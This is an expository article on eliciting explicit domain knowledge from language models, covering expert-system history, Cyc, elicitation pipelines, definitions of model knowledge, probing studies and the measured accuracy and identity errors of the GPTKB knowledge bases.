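# Language Models as Sources of Explicit Domain Knowledge: How Reliable It Is and How to Check It

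## Background: asking a model instead of an expert

Knowledge elicitation means getting a person or program to state knowledge in a form that others can inspect and use. For most of the history of artificial intelligence, the source was a human specialist, whose answers a trained interviewer turned into facts and rules for a computer. Large language models, programs trained on enormous collections of text, are a second source. A user can ask one for the facts of a subject and have thousands of statements within an hour. It remains unclear how many of these statements are true, what is missing, whether their formal versions mean what they should, and how to find the errors.

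A reasoning system is a program that derives conclusions, plans or predictions from explicit knowledge. It needs a knowledge base, which is a stored collection of facts and rules that a program can query, and a procedure that combines those facts and rules. For example, a hypothetical kitchen advice system tells cooks which dishes are unsafe for a guest with an allergy. Its knowledge base holds the facts "Battenberg cake has marzipan as an ingredient" and "marzipan contains almond", and the rule that a dish contains whatever its ingredients contain. The procedure matches the rule against the two facts to derive "Battenberg cake contains almond", which nobody has entered, and it can print those steps as an explanation.

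Early programs mixed knowledge with code. In the first version of DENDRAL, a chemistry program of the 1960s, the atomic weight of carbon was written into the code, and a programmer had to rewrite that code for every new element. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *Knowledge Engineering*, recall that moving such facts into tables made new ones trivial to add. Obtaining the knowledge remained the bottleneck.

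### Expert systems and Cyc

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s applied a large amount of knowledge from one narrow field. Mycin, built at Stanford, held rules that linked symptoms and test results to infections and treatments. A knowledge engineer interviewed the specialist and encoded the answers. In one session from 1974, the user typed in a rule that if an organism from the blood is an anaerobic gram-negative rod and probably entered through the gut, it is probably a bacteroides, with a certainty of 0.9. Mycin translated the rule into code, then displayed an English translation of the code for the user to approve. The engineer then reran old cases to check whether the new rule had caused errors and took any errors back to the specialist, who tried new cases until one went wrong and the process started again. Buchanan and Shortliffe considered the time this took one of the key problems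 in building an expert system.

Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) report in *What Should an LLM Know?* that knowledge engineers of the period expected five to ten rules per expert per day. Industrial systems needed thousands. R1, later called XCON, completed customers' orders for VAX computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation and worked out how the 90 or so components fitted together. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) report in *Expert Systems* that its growth from about 700 rules to 3,500 took more than 50 person-years. That is fewer than 70 finished rules per person-year, though the time also went into programming and testing. Even so, R1 reportedly earned back its development cost every few months.

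The slow part of building a knowledge base was getting knowledge from experts and deciding how to represent it. Specialists tend to describe their work to outsiders in terms too coarse for solving real cases, and they skip steps they no longer notice. Bobrow and colleagues therefore advised engineers to watch experts solve problems rather than rely on their descriptions. Experts also work differently from one another. The builders of the Dipmeter Advisor, an oil-exploration system at Schlumberger, learned late in the project that the specialist behind their first knowledge base had a very different style from a number of colleagues. Even with a willing, articulate expert, someone still has to decide how much detail to represent and where each rule stops applying.

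Expert systems failed abruptly outside their narrow fields. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, blamed this brittleness on a lack of common sense and proposed to write common sense down. They planned to encode encyclopedia articles along with whatever each author had assumed the reader would know. For example, "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened" makes sense only to a reader who assumes that Wellington was still alive and heard the news. They estimated that encoding 30,000 short articles, at a paragraph per person per day, would take about 150 person-years.

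After ten years, the Cyc project had produced roughly a million handwritten axioms, which took a person-century of work. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples such as "You have to be awake to eat". People rarely print such statements because they would confuse or insult the reader. The statements also hold only by default. For example, Cyc's builders entered the assertion that one can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, which is false during heart surgery. Cyc therefore ties each assertion to the contexts in which it holds.

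*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) reports that Cyc had taken 2,000 person-years of work by 2023 and that its knowledge base held tens of millions of assertions. It says the system often produces arguments a hundred steps long within seconds. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025), which draws on archives, calls the project a failure that spent $200 million without reaching the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting. The two accounts do agree on the labour of entering knowledge by hand.

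### The forms knowledge can take

The kitchen system could use any of the following.

- A sentence states something in ordinary language: "Marzipan contains almonds and sugar."
- A triple is a fact written as subject, relation and object: (marzipan, contains, almond).
- An if-then rule licenses a new conclusion whenever its conditions hold: if a dish has an ingredient, and the ingredient contains a substance, then the dish contains that substance.
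- An action model lists what an action requires and what it changes: frying requires hot oil, and it leaves traces of the food in the oil.
- A causal graph has arrows running from causes to effects: from a shared fryer to prawn traces in the chips, and from there to an allergic reaction.
- A probability puts a number on a claim: the chance that chips from a shared fryer carry prawn traces is, say, 0.3.

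Some of these can express more than others. A triple holds two things and one relation, so it can't hold "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which relates three things. "Every Swede has a king" and "every Swede has a mother" have the same form, but all Swedes share one king, while they don't all share one mother. A rule language with quantifiers, symbols for "every" and "some", can express this difference, but reasoning in it is slower. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc's general theorem prover, the only component able in principle to handle everything in Cyc's logic, timed out on more than a million queries in a row. The team switched it off and relied on about 1,100 specialised reasoners.

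### How a language model comes to hold facts

Given any text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training repeats this prediction across a huge body of text and adjusts the model's parameters (billions of numbers) to make the actual next token more probable. Cookbooks, food labels and forum posts often mention marzipan and almonds together, so a model trained on them gives "almonds" a high probability after the words "The main ingredient of marzipan is".

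The model has no entry for marzipan that anyone could look up. The fact exists as a tendency spread across the parameters and appears only in response to a prompt. *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Yates and colleagues, 2021) contrasts lookup with prediction, noting that an engineer can list everything in a knowledge base or check whether it contains a given fact, but can do neither with a model. To get a triple from a prediction, the user supplies the subject and the relation and takes the model's completion as the object. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, completed "Alan Turing was born in" with "London", which gives (Alan Turing, born in, London).

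In closed-book elicitation, the model answers from its training alone, without documents or search. In extraction from documents, the user supplies a text, such as a wholesaler's ingredient lists, and the model converts it into triples. A checker can compare each extracted triple with the passage it came from, but a closed-book triple has no such passage. *Data Therapist* (Shin, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) reverses the roles by having GPT-4 question human specialists about their own datasets and organise the answers, so the knowledge still comes from people.

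### From prompt to knowledge base

Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, propose building expert systems from a model's answers in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules. Their pipeline is more or less typical.

To set the scope, the user first names a root topic, such as Plato, and limits how many related concepts each query may return and how many rounds outward the search may go. A short list fixes the names of the relations, such as "causes", "implies" and "written_by". For the kitchen system, the scope might be European restaurant dishes and the 14 allergens that EU law requires on labels, with "has ingredient" and "contains" as the only relations. Without such a list, the model may write "contains" in one answer and "is made with" in the next, and a rule about "contains"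 will miss the second.

The prompt then asks for related concepts, the relations among them and a short explanation of each relation, all in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. Each new concept goes into a queue and becomes the topic of a later prompt. Two rounds of expansion at 30 concepts per query take nearly a thousand queries and yield about 25,000 facts in roughly an hour. A script parses each answer into Prolog, so the marzipan triple becomes `contains(marzipan, almond)`, and keeps the explanation as a comment beside it.

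Next, the script merges duplicates by normalising the wording and dropping repeated facts. This handles "Marzipan" and "marzipan", but matching the spelling can't determine whether "ground almonds" and "almond flour" are the same ingredient, because that depends on what the terms mean.

A Prolog interpreter checks that the file is well formed. Four decades ago, Emycin, a rule-writing tool that grew out of Mycin, checked more than syntax. It caught misspelt terms and illegal values, compared each new rule with the existing ones, and reported contradictions and redundancies to the expert. Rules can be consistent with each other and still be false, so in Garrido-Merchán and Puente's design a human expert reads the file and corrects it. In their own samples, on famous writers, philosophers and historical events, over 99 percent of the statements were right before correction. The last step is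 to load the file into the inference engine and query it.

### Three errors in the kitchen

Suppose three mistakes remain in the kitchen system after all these steps. Suppose also that the system follows a common convention and treats a substance as absent whenever it cannot derive that the substance is present. The system, the errors and the advice are all invented.

| Error | Content of the knowledge base | Question | Advice | Correct answer |
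|---|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | (tahini, contains, peanut) | Can a guest with a peanut allergy eat the hummus? | No | Yes, tahini is sesame paste |
| Missing fact | No entry for fish in Worcestershire sauce | Can a guest with a fish allergy eat the Welsh rarebit? | Yes | No, the sauce contains anchovies |
| Badly written rule | A dish contains a substance if every ingredient contains it | Can a guest with an almond allergy eat the Battenberg cake? | Yes | No, the marzipan contains almond |

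The false fact only makes someone miss out on a plate of hummus. It becomes dangerous if it replaces the true one, because a guest with a sesame allergy will then be told the hummus is safe. The missing fact is dangerous even if nothing false replaces it, and an expert who checks the file line by line will find no errors.

In the last case, every fact is true, but the English sentence "a dish contains whatever its ingredients contain" is ambiguous in a way a cook wouldn't notice. It is meant to say that a dish contains almond if any of its ingredients does. It can also be read as requiring every ingredient to contain almond, and then the cake passes as safe because flour and eggs do not. Prolog accepts either version of the rule without an error. Under the faulty version, a dish entered without any ingredients trivially satisfies "every ingredient", so the system would report that it contains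 all 14 allergens.

Errors of this kind are older than language models. The staff who maintained R1 sorted complaints into categories that included wrong component descriptions, wrong configuration knowledge and incomplete configuration knowledge, and made a named person responsible for each.

### Hope and doubt

Lenat and Marcus want systems that can show the full reasoning behind an answer, with a recorded source for every fact and rule, so that an outsider can audit it. An explicit knowledge base allows this, but filling one by hand took Cyc four decades. A language model could supply candidate entries instead. In one of Lenat and Marcus's schemes, the model translates English sentences into CycL, Cyc's logical language, and Cyc tests each candidate by trying to prove and disprove it from what it already contains. Garrido-Merchán and Puente suggest a similar division of labour, with a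 human expert as the judge. In both schemes, errors end up in a file that people can read, and an editor can fix one permanently by deleting the line. Razniewski and colleagues point out that a wrong tendency in a model's parameters can't be corrected so directly.

Training a model to predict the next token favours plausible text, which is often true but need not be. Lenat and Marcus recount the case of a physician who asked ChatGPT for a source and received a reference with a real journal, real authors and an article that did not exist. When Razniewski and colleagues gave GPT-3 the words "Alan Turing married", its top completion was "Sara Lavington". Turing never married, and the public knowledge base Wikidata explicitly records that he had no spouse. Newer models have since replaced both systems, so these examples are no guide to current error rates, but they illustrate how next-token prediction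 produces a likely-looking name whether or not a true one exists.

Formal languages add a further risk, because an incorrect translation can look correct. The Cyc team asked GPT-3 to translate into CycL a question about whether you touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain day. The answer amazed them at first glance, but on closer reading they found that it had the date touching the object and left out "you".

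There is also knowledge that nobody writes down. Lenat and Marcus searched the web for whether people believe that cats can breathe, and found tens of millions of results on related questions but none on that one. A model can still get such a question right by generalising from related text, which weakens this evidence against models, but it is still a reason to check whether they have gaps in this kind of knowledge.

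Srinivasan and Menzies tested whether having a language model write out its domain knowledge helps it tune software. The model proposed settings for 49 tasks, with only 24 measurements allowed per task. Writing out the rules of the domain first worked no better than showing the model a few measured examples. When the model also checked each proposal against those rules and revised any that broke them, the method reached the best statistical rank on 44 of the 49 tasks. On eight further tasks, human specialists corrected the rules in a handful of short emails, and the method reached the top rank on seven. A simple search method that used no language model did equally well on those eight tasks. Because the experiment measured how good the settings were, a false rule that led to good settings would have counted as a success.

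## What it means for a model to know something

The anchovies could be missing from the kitchen system for two reasons. The model may never have learned that Worcestershire sauce contains fish, or the fact may be stored in the model but missing from its response to the script's prompt. A better prompt can help only in the second case.

What a model states, what it holds internally and what is true can therefore differ. Anyone can read the statement and, with the bottle in hand, check the label. What the model holds is harder to establish, because researchers have to infer it from the model's internal computations or from its answers under conditions that make recall easy. The model's entry about peanuts in tahini was false. It also left out the anchovies, a true entry that it may or may not have held internally.

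### Five definitions of knowledge

Philosophers disagree about what knowledge requires beyond being right. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five of their definitions to language models.

- True belief: the statement is true, and the model gives it high confidence relative to the alternatives. The model must also believe whatever follows from the statement and nothing that contradicts it.
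- Justified true belief: the model believes a truth, and there is a justification for it, such as a sound chain of reasoning or a training document that states it.
- Knowledge as a basic notion: knowledge does not break down into belief plus other ingredients. A model knows whatever is in its "knowledge bank", which on the loosest reading means whatever it outputs.
- Intellectual virtue: the model believes a truth, and does so only because of a process that aims at truth. Nobody has an agreed test for this in a model.
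- Predictive success: the model believes a truth, and the relevant things that follow from it usually come out right as well.

Whether a model knows something depends on the definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, about platypuses. It answered that they are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The two answers about eggs imply that a platypus is not a mammal, which contradicts its first answer, so the model fails the true-belief definition. It meets the justification definition because it could list the features that make a platypus a mammal, and the predictive-success definition because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right about nearly every mammal. But a reasoning system can derive a contradiction from these answers unless its builders mark the egg rule as a default that allows exceptions, as Cyc's builders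 did with their rules.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists. When asked whether the language models of the day knew anything, 54 percent of the philosophers said no and 11 percent said yes, while 31 percent of the computer scientists said no and 34 percent said yes. Large majorities in both groups favoured defining knowledge as intellectual virtue, which is also the hardest definition to test. Both groups rejected treating knowledge as a basic notion, with 84 percent of the philosophers against it. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, nevertheless classify the 101 million triples they drew from GPT-4o-mini as knowledge in this basic sense, because some are false or inconsistent. They consider "belief base" as apt a name for the result as "knowledge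 base".

### Settled and unsettled answers

Most of these definitions require belief, and a single answer can't show whether the model has a settled belief or picked the answer at random. *KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collects 100 answers to each question, using 20 paraphrases of it, and runs a series of statistical tests on the counts to check whether most of the answers are invalid, whether the valid ones look like random guessing, and which answer or answers stand out. The results give each question one of five statuses. The counts below are invented, for the question of which nut marzipan is made from.

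| Status | Almond | Hazelnut | Walnut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent correct | 90 | 6 | 4 |
| Conflicting correct | 48 | 47 | 5 |
| Absent | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| Conflicting wrong | 5 | 48 | 47 |
| Consistent wrong | 6 | 90 | 4 |

A single uncertainty score would barely distinguish some of these cases. Answers split 45, 45 and 10 percent have almost the same entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, as answers split 60, 20 and 20 percent, but only the second split has one answer that is clearly more common than the others.

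Across nine open models and four sets of questions, Xiao and colleagues found consistent answers, right or wrong, more often than conflicting ones. When answers did conflict, the correct one was usually among the leading answers. The models were consistently correct less often on medical questions than on general ones. For someone building a knowledge base, "consistent wrong" is the worst status, because asking again seems to confirm the error. The method assigns the status "absent" whenever a model mostly refuses to answer, but a refusal does not show that the model lacks the fact.

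### Hidden knowledge

KScope works entirely from outputs. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models hold more facts than their outputs express, which required a definition of knowledge that applies to both. Theirs is based on ranking. For a given question, they collect right answers, including different names for the same thing, and plausible wrong ones, and pair every right answer with every wrong one. Some scoring method then gives each answer a number, and the model's knowledge according to that method is

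K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs).

A model fully knows the answer if K is 1. The full definition also averages K over all phrasings of the question, but the experiment used only one.

External scores use only the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs. Gekhman and colleagues tested three: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a probe, a simple classifier trained to separate right answers from wrong ones using the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. They say the model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks answers better than every external score does.

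The study tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. It sampled 1,000 answers for each question, had another language model grade them, and added the reference answer if it was missing. The probe beat the best external score for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40 percent, ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma.

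One of the questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. Volvo Buses makes this bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" about 0.01. Two right answers and four wrong ones made eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Generation probability ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, the "True" score in five, and the probe in all eight. Yet the model did not produce "Volvo Buses" once in 1,000 attempts. On 9 percent of all the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Repeating the prompt would almost never get such facts into a knowledge base.

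"Knows" may be too strong a word for this, since most people mean more by belief than ranking one answer above four others. The probe ranked the right answer, "Volvo Buses", first, but gave it a 0.465 chance of being correct and so did not classify it as right.

Researchers also dispute what probes measure. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained and tested probes on true and false statements altered with typos, odd word order or translation. The probes separated true from false almost perfectly for simple statements in their original form, but did worse the less a statement resembled ordinary training text. Their performance fell even on questions that the model had answered correctly. Either the model's knowledge of a fact depends on familiar phrasing, or probes measure that knowledge poorly.

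*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) judges what a model knows from its answers, without examining its internal states. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it, and as known only if the model answers questions about it in two wordings and in both directions, from subject to object and back. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 percent of 2,150 facts, but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third when answering directly. When they could reason first, they still failed to recall 11 to 12 percent. A long passage can help a model guess, though the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. Wikipedia is also about the most favourable source for such a test.

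Other experiments suggest that models hold facts they fail to produce. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the models' errors on answers longer than one token. The first token gives away part of the answer, so a correction alone doesn't prove that the model held the fact. In a control, however, models continued a correct first token more confidently than a wrong one that they had been equally likely to produce.

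Training can help a model state some of the knowledge that it stores but does not give when asked directly. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for writing triples that helped a second model answer a question. According to a language-model judge, more than half of the triples contained knowledge that direct prompting did not elicit. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) finds that rewarding a model's own rare correct answers makes its recall reliable, as long as the model already produces the right answer at least occasionally.

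### From a reliable statement to an entry

It takes four premises, each open to objection, to get from "the model reliably states this" to "this can go into the knowledge base as knowledge." A builder who sees the same answer every time will be tempted to make that inference.

1. The model gives the same answer however one asks. Builders usually try only a few prompts. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, took questions that one 7-billion-parameter model had answered correctly and varied their wording, format, context and language. Accuracy was 84 percent where the model's internal representation of the fact was stable and 66 percent where it wasn't.
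2. If the model states something reliably, it believes it. The statement may instead reflect words that often occur together. Asked which awards Alan Turing had won, GPT-3 put the Turing Award first, as Razniewski and colleagues report. The prize is named after Turing, who never won it.
3. What the model believes is true. The "consistent wrong" status exists because this sometimes fails.
4. A true belief is knowledge. In a well-known type of counterexample, which goes back to the philosopher Edmund Gettier, a man mistakes a dog for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, out of his sight. His belief is true and he has a reason for it, but he is right by luck.

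The third premise matters most for a knowledge base, since a false entry does the same damage whatever produced it. The objection about luck also matters in practice. Suppose a model has no information about an obscure composer and correctly infers from her Italian surname that she was born in Italy, giving the same answer every time. That entry does no harm, but the same inference will just as consistently give an Italian birthplace to a composer with an Italian surname who was born in Buenos Aires. Largely for this reason, Calderon and colleagues put facts that a model has not encoded and gets right only by reasoning in a separate category, and regard them as less reliable.

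A model may answer a question correctly in only one wording. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that can say where Oasis played their first gig but can't name the band when asked who first played at the Boardwalk club. By their definition, the model doesn't know the fact. The triple is still true, and once it is in a knowledge base, a program can look it up by band or by venue. Rejecting every answer that fails on rewording would therefore discard some correct entries.

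Widely repeated errors are worse because they can pass every consistency test. Many people believe that cooking removes all the alcohol from a sauce, when some of it usually remains. A model trained on their recipes might repeat the claim in any wording, with high confidence and a plausible explanation about boiling points, and so mislead someone who avoids alcohol. A model may also not state a fact it has learned, so an omission is only weak evidence that it lacks the fact.

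### Knowledge of the world or of the task

A model that answers most questions correctly might still lack what people ordinarily call knowledge. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, grant language models "instrumental knowledge", the ability to perform tasks, including giving true and relevant answers. People also have "worldly knowledge", which rests on a world model, an internal representation of objects, places and agents that preserves their structure and how they affect one another. For example, a person can work out from how things roll and fall that a ball balances more easily on a box than a box does on a ball.

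Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 about the ball and the box ten times, and it was right every time. When they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", it was wrong eight times out of ten. The physics had not changed, so one explanation is that the model compared how plausible the phrases sounded. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, but a correct answer alone still doesn't show how a model reached it.

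Predicting text can produce a world model, at least in a small domain. Yildirim and Paul describe a model that other researchers trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Those researchers could read the state of the whole board from the model's internal activations, and when they altered that internal board, the model's predicted moves changed to match. But training took more than a million examples, and an Othello board has just 64 squares, each with its own token. Evidence from ordinary language was weaker. In one study, the similarities between colours in language models correlated at only about 0.2 with the similarities people perceive.

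Yildirim and Paul suspect that a model acquires as much worldly knowledge as is useful for its common training tasks, because detailed world models take a lot of resources. If they are right, the kitchen builder has more reason to trust "marzipan contains almond", which countless texts repeat, than an answer about how far prawn traces spread through a fryer of a particular size, because that answer requires something closer to a simulation.

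### Useful without knowing

A builder can ask only how often a model's statements are true, without settling whether the model knows anything, just as sailors rely on a tide almanac even though it has no beliefs. Razniewski and colleagues argue that a language model cannot replace a knowledge base, but they still see a use for it as a "second opinion". If someone proposes adding to a knowledge base that Leonardo da Vinci won the Turing Award, the model's low confidence in the claim is a reason to reject it. This requires only that the model's confidence has some connection with the truth.

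The defence works, but it requires more of the model than it may seem to. The almanac's compilers calculated the tides by a method that others can examine, every copy gives the same figure for the same harbour and hour, and anyone can check last year's edition against the actual tides. A model can change its answer when the question is reworded, and accuracy on well-known dishes doesn't guarantee accuracy on regional ones. Before using a model like an almanac, a builder has to measure how often it is right on the subject in question.

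## Accuracy: how many statements are true

Accuracy is the share of stated items that are true. If the kitchen system holds 1,000 entries and 950 are true, its accuracy is 95 percent. The missing anchovies do not lower that figure, because accuracy covers only the entries in the system.

The number of statements counted as true depends on which labels and evidence the checker uses and whether the model was allowed to leave questions unanswered.

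### Labels, evidence and the option of silence

Web pages often don't settle whether a triple is true, so *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) uses four labels instead of two. A triple is true if web sources directly support it, plausible if it fits them but none states it, implausible if it does not fit them, and false if they contradict it. The paper's checker accepted that Calusa Beach is in Monroe County, Florida, and rejected unemployment as the main subject of *The Theory of Wages*, a book by the economist John Hicks. That rejection is debatable, since a book about wages may discuss unemployment at length.

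The web is also an imperfect standard. No page may mention which oil a village chip shop fries in, so a true triple about it would be rated plausible at best. A common but false belief, such as that cooking removes all the alcohol from a sauce, could be rated true.

Accuracy can depend just as much on whether the model may decline to answer. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions. If it has to answer them all and guesses four of the other 40 correctly, its accuracy is 64 percent. With the same knowledge, its accuracy would be 100 percent if it could decline and did so whenever it didn't know the answer.

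Hu and colleagues compared three models when choosing one for their 2026 crawl. GPT-5.1 gave a median of 47 triples per subject, and 83.5 percent of a sample were true. GPT-5-mini gave 33 triples per subject, with 70.5 percent true. GPT-5-nano, the smallest model, gave 8 triples per subject, with 86.5 percent true. They chose GPT-5.1, which would supply several times as many true triples as GPT-5-nano despite its slightly lower accuracy.

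### How the GPTKB crawl works

GPTKB is a series of three knowledge bases that Hu, Nguyen, Razniewski and others built from the closed-book answers of OpenAI models. Hu and colleagues developed this method on GPT-4o-mini.

1. The crawl starts from one subject, the seed. Theirs was Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who in 1945 imagined organising knowledge by links between documents.
2. A script asks the model for facts about the seed in the form of triples. The prompt asks for more triples about famous subjects than about obscure ones.
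3. The model sorts the objects of those triples. Names of particular people, places, organisations and works go into a queue, while dates, numbers and phrases do not. In early trials without a good filter, the crawl wandered off into vocabulary and translations.
4. Each name in the queue becomes the subject of a new prompt. The crawl reached the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three. Names at the same number of steps from the seed form a layer.
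5. After ten layers, a program merges duplicates. It treats two relation names, such as "isA" and "instanceOf", as one if their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) are similar enough. It merges two people if they have the same birth date, similar names and 30 percent of their triples in common.

The choice of seed subject makes little difference, because subjects in general knowledge are so densely linked that a crawl from almost any well-connected one soon reaches the same set. This crawl queried the model on 5.8 million names and got a non-empty answer for half of them. It took 27 hours and cost about $3,500, including trial runs.

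The merging step can turn true statements into false ones. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) found that in the second version the program had merged "founder" with "founder of". "Founder" links a company to a person, and "founder of" links a person to a company, so after the merge some companies appear to have founded people.

### From 31 to 94.5 percent

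The headline results of the three versions look like a steep climb.

| | GPTKB 1.0 | GPTKB 1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o-mini (2024) | GPT-4.1 (2025) | GPT-5.1 (2025) |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| True | 31% | 75.5% | 94.5% |
| Plausible | 61% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Implausible | 1% | no such label | 1.0% |
| False | 7% | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| Judge | language model with web snippets | language model with web snippets | human with web pages |
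| Sample | 1,000 triples | 1,000 triples | 200 triples |

Better models account for part of the rise. Hu and colleagues ran the first version's pipeline on three models, with about 20,000 entities each, and judged the results in the same way. The share of statements judged true was 38 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 69 percent for Llama 3.1 70B and 78 percent for GPT-4o.

Between the first two versions, however, the false rate nearly tripled, even though GPT-4.1 is a much stronger model than GPT-4o-mini. The plausible rate fell from 61 to 5 percent, so the judge evidently labeled far more triples either true or false. One likely reason is that GPT-4o-mini often gave wordy objects, such as "various fish species" for the wildlife of the river Elbe, and web snippets seldom confirm or contradict such phrases. Counting the plausible triples as true reverses the order of the two versions, giving 92 percent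 for the first and 80.5 percent for the second.

In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also checked 100 triples from the second version by hand. They found 75 percent true, almost exactly the automatic judge's figure, but only 14 percent false. They could not decide the other 11 percent, mostly because parts of those triples made no sense.

The third version changed both the pipeline and the evaluation. Every entity now has a one-sentence description, which the script includes in the prompt when it asks for facts. The judge also reads this description. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that withholding the descriptions from an automatic judge lowered the true rate from 92.8 to 80.0 percent and raised the false rate from 0.5 to 7.7 percent. The judges of the earlier versions had no descriptions either, so 80.0 percent is the fairer figure to compare with the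 75.5 percent of GPTKB 1.5.

A description can legitimately help a judge by making clear which of several people called John Martin a triple is about. But GPT-5.1 wrote the descriptions, and a judge who trusts one may then trust a false triple, a risk Hu and colleagues acknowledge. The 94.5 percent figure applies only if a reasoning system keeps the descriptions and uses them. If it copies just the three parts of each triple, the figure is probably closer to 80 percent. Even the 94.5 percent is slightly uncertain, because the human judge was one of the knowledge base's builders, and a second builder who checked half of the sample judged 90 percent true.

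Older knowledge bases give an idea of what accuracy counts as good. *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (Veseli, Singhania and colleagues, 2023) notes that Yago, which draws mainly on Wikipedia and Wikidata, has a validated accuracy above 95 percent. Google kept its Knowledge Vault out of production partly because its accuracy fell short of 99 percent.

Exam results are a poor substitute for such checks. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, but Ghosh and colleagues report 75 percent accuracy for its triples. In a crawl, the model has to produce answers without options to choose from, on subjects that nobody has picked.

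### Munich the city and Munich the film

The descriptions are meant to prevent identity errors, in which a knowledge base treats two things as one or counts one thing twice. The first two versions of GPTKB identify an entity only by its name. In the triple (Europe, has major city, Munich), "Munich" is the capital of Bavaria. In the triple (Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich), it is a 2005 Steven Spielberg film in which Amalric, a French actor, appeared. Both triples are true, but a program that treats equal names as the same entity will infer that Amalric's notable work is the capital of Bavaria. The crawl also queries "Munich" only once, so it retrieves facts about the city and none about the film.

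The reverse error occurs when one thing has several names. "Île-de-France" and "Île-de-France region" become two entries, each with some of the facts.

GPTKB 2.0 gives every entity a number and a description. When a new triple mentions Munich, for example, the pipeline finds the five existing entities with the most similar names and gives them to GPT-5-mini, along with their descriptions and the triple. The model selects one of the five, rejects them all, or marks the case as unsure. If it rejects them all, GPT-5.1 writes a description of the new entity based on the triple. A second round then compares this description with those of existing entities that have exactly the same name. Five candidates are sometimes too few because some names are extremely common, such as "Faculty of Law", which 309 different entities share in the finished knowledge base.

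Hu and colleagues checked 400 of these decisions by hand.

| Decision | Same name | Different names |
|---|---|---|
| Merge into one entity | 98 of 100 correct | 91 of 100 correct |
| Keep apart | 100 of 100 correct | 95 of 100 correct |

Overall, 94.5 percent of the merges and 97.5 percent of the splits were right. The 95 percent figure may be slightly too high, because the checkers looked for duplicates only among the 20 entities with the most similar names. In one of the two wrong merges of entities with the same name, the pipeline mistook Eleonora Gonzaga, the mother of a sixteenth-century duke of Urbino, for a later Eleonora Gonzaga who married Emperor Ferdinand II in 1622. As a result, the knowledge base wrongly lists the later Eleonora as an influence on the duke.

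A checker who reads triples one at a time will miss many identity errors. When names serve as identifiers, a query for the members of the eurozone returns 365 entities. GPTKB 2.0 returns 30, and the correct number is 21. "France is a member" and "the French Republic is a member" are both true, so each would pass an accuracy check, and the duplication shows up only when someone counts the members. In the kitchen system, a merging step that treated "coconut milk" and "milk" as one ingredient would put dairy warnings on curries made with coconut milk.

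### Accuracy in the long tail

Tests often leave out the long tail, the very many subjects about which little has been written. Veseli and colleagues studied BERT, a Google model from 2018, and measured what share of known facts it could supply while staying at least 90 percent accurate. On an existing test, whose subjects all had Wikipedia pages, BERT could supply 60 percent of capitals and 86 percent of manufacturers. On a random sample from Wikidata, the shares were 1 and 3 percent. Part of the drop occurred because only the random sample included answers longer than one token, which BERT could not produce. Native languages fell only from 68 to 61 percent, perhaps because there are few possible answers and a person's name gives a strong hint. BERT is long obsolete, but accuracy on famous subjects is still a poor guide to accuracy on obscure ones. This is one reason to be careful with the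 accuracy of over 99 percent that Garrido-Merchán and Puente found for famous writers, philosophers and historical events.

A crawl reaches more obscure subjects the further it gets from the seed. In GPTKB 1.0, accuracy fell with distance: 38 percent of triples were true in the first five layers and 31 percent over all ten. The share of entities that web searches could confirm as real also fell, to about 70 percent by the tenth layer. Some of the unconfirmed entities were made up to continue a series, such as "Agent 71" and "Agent 72".

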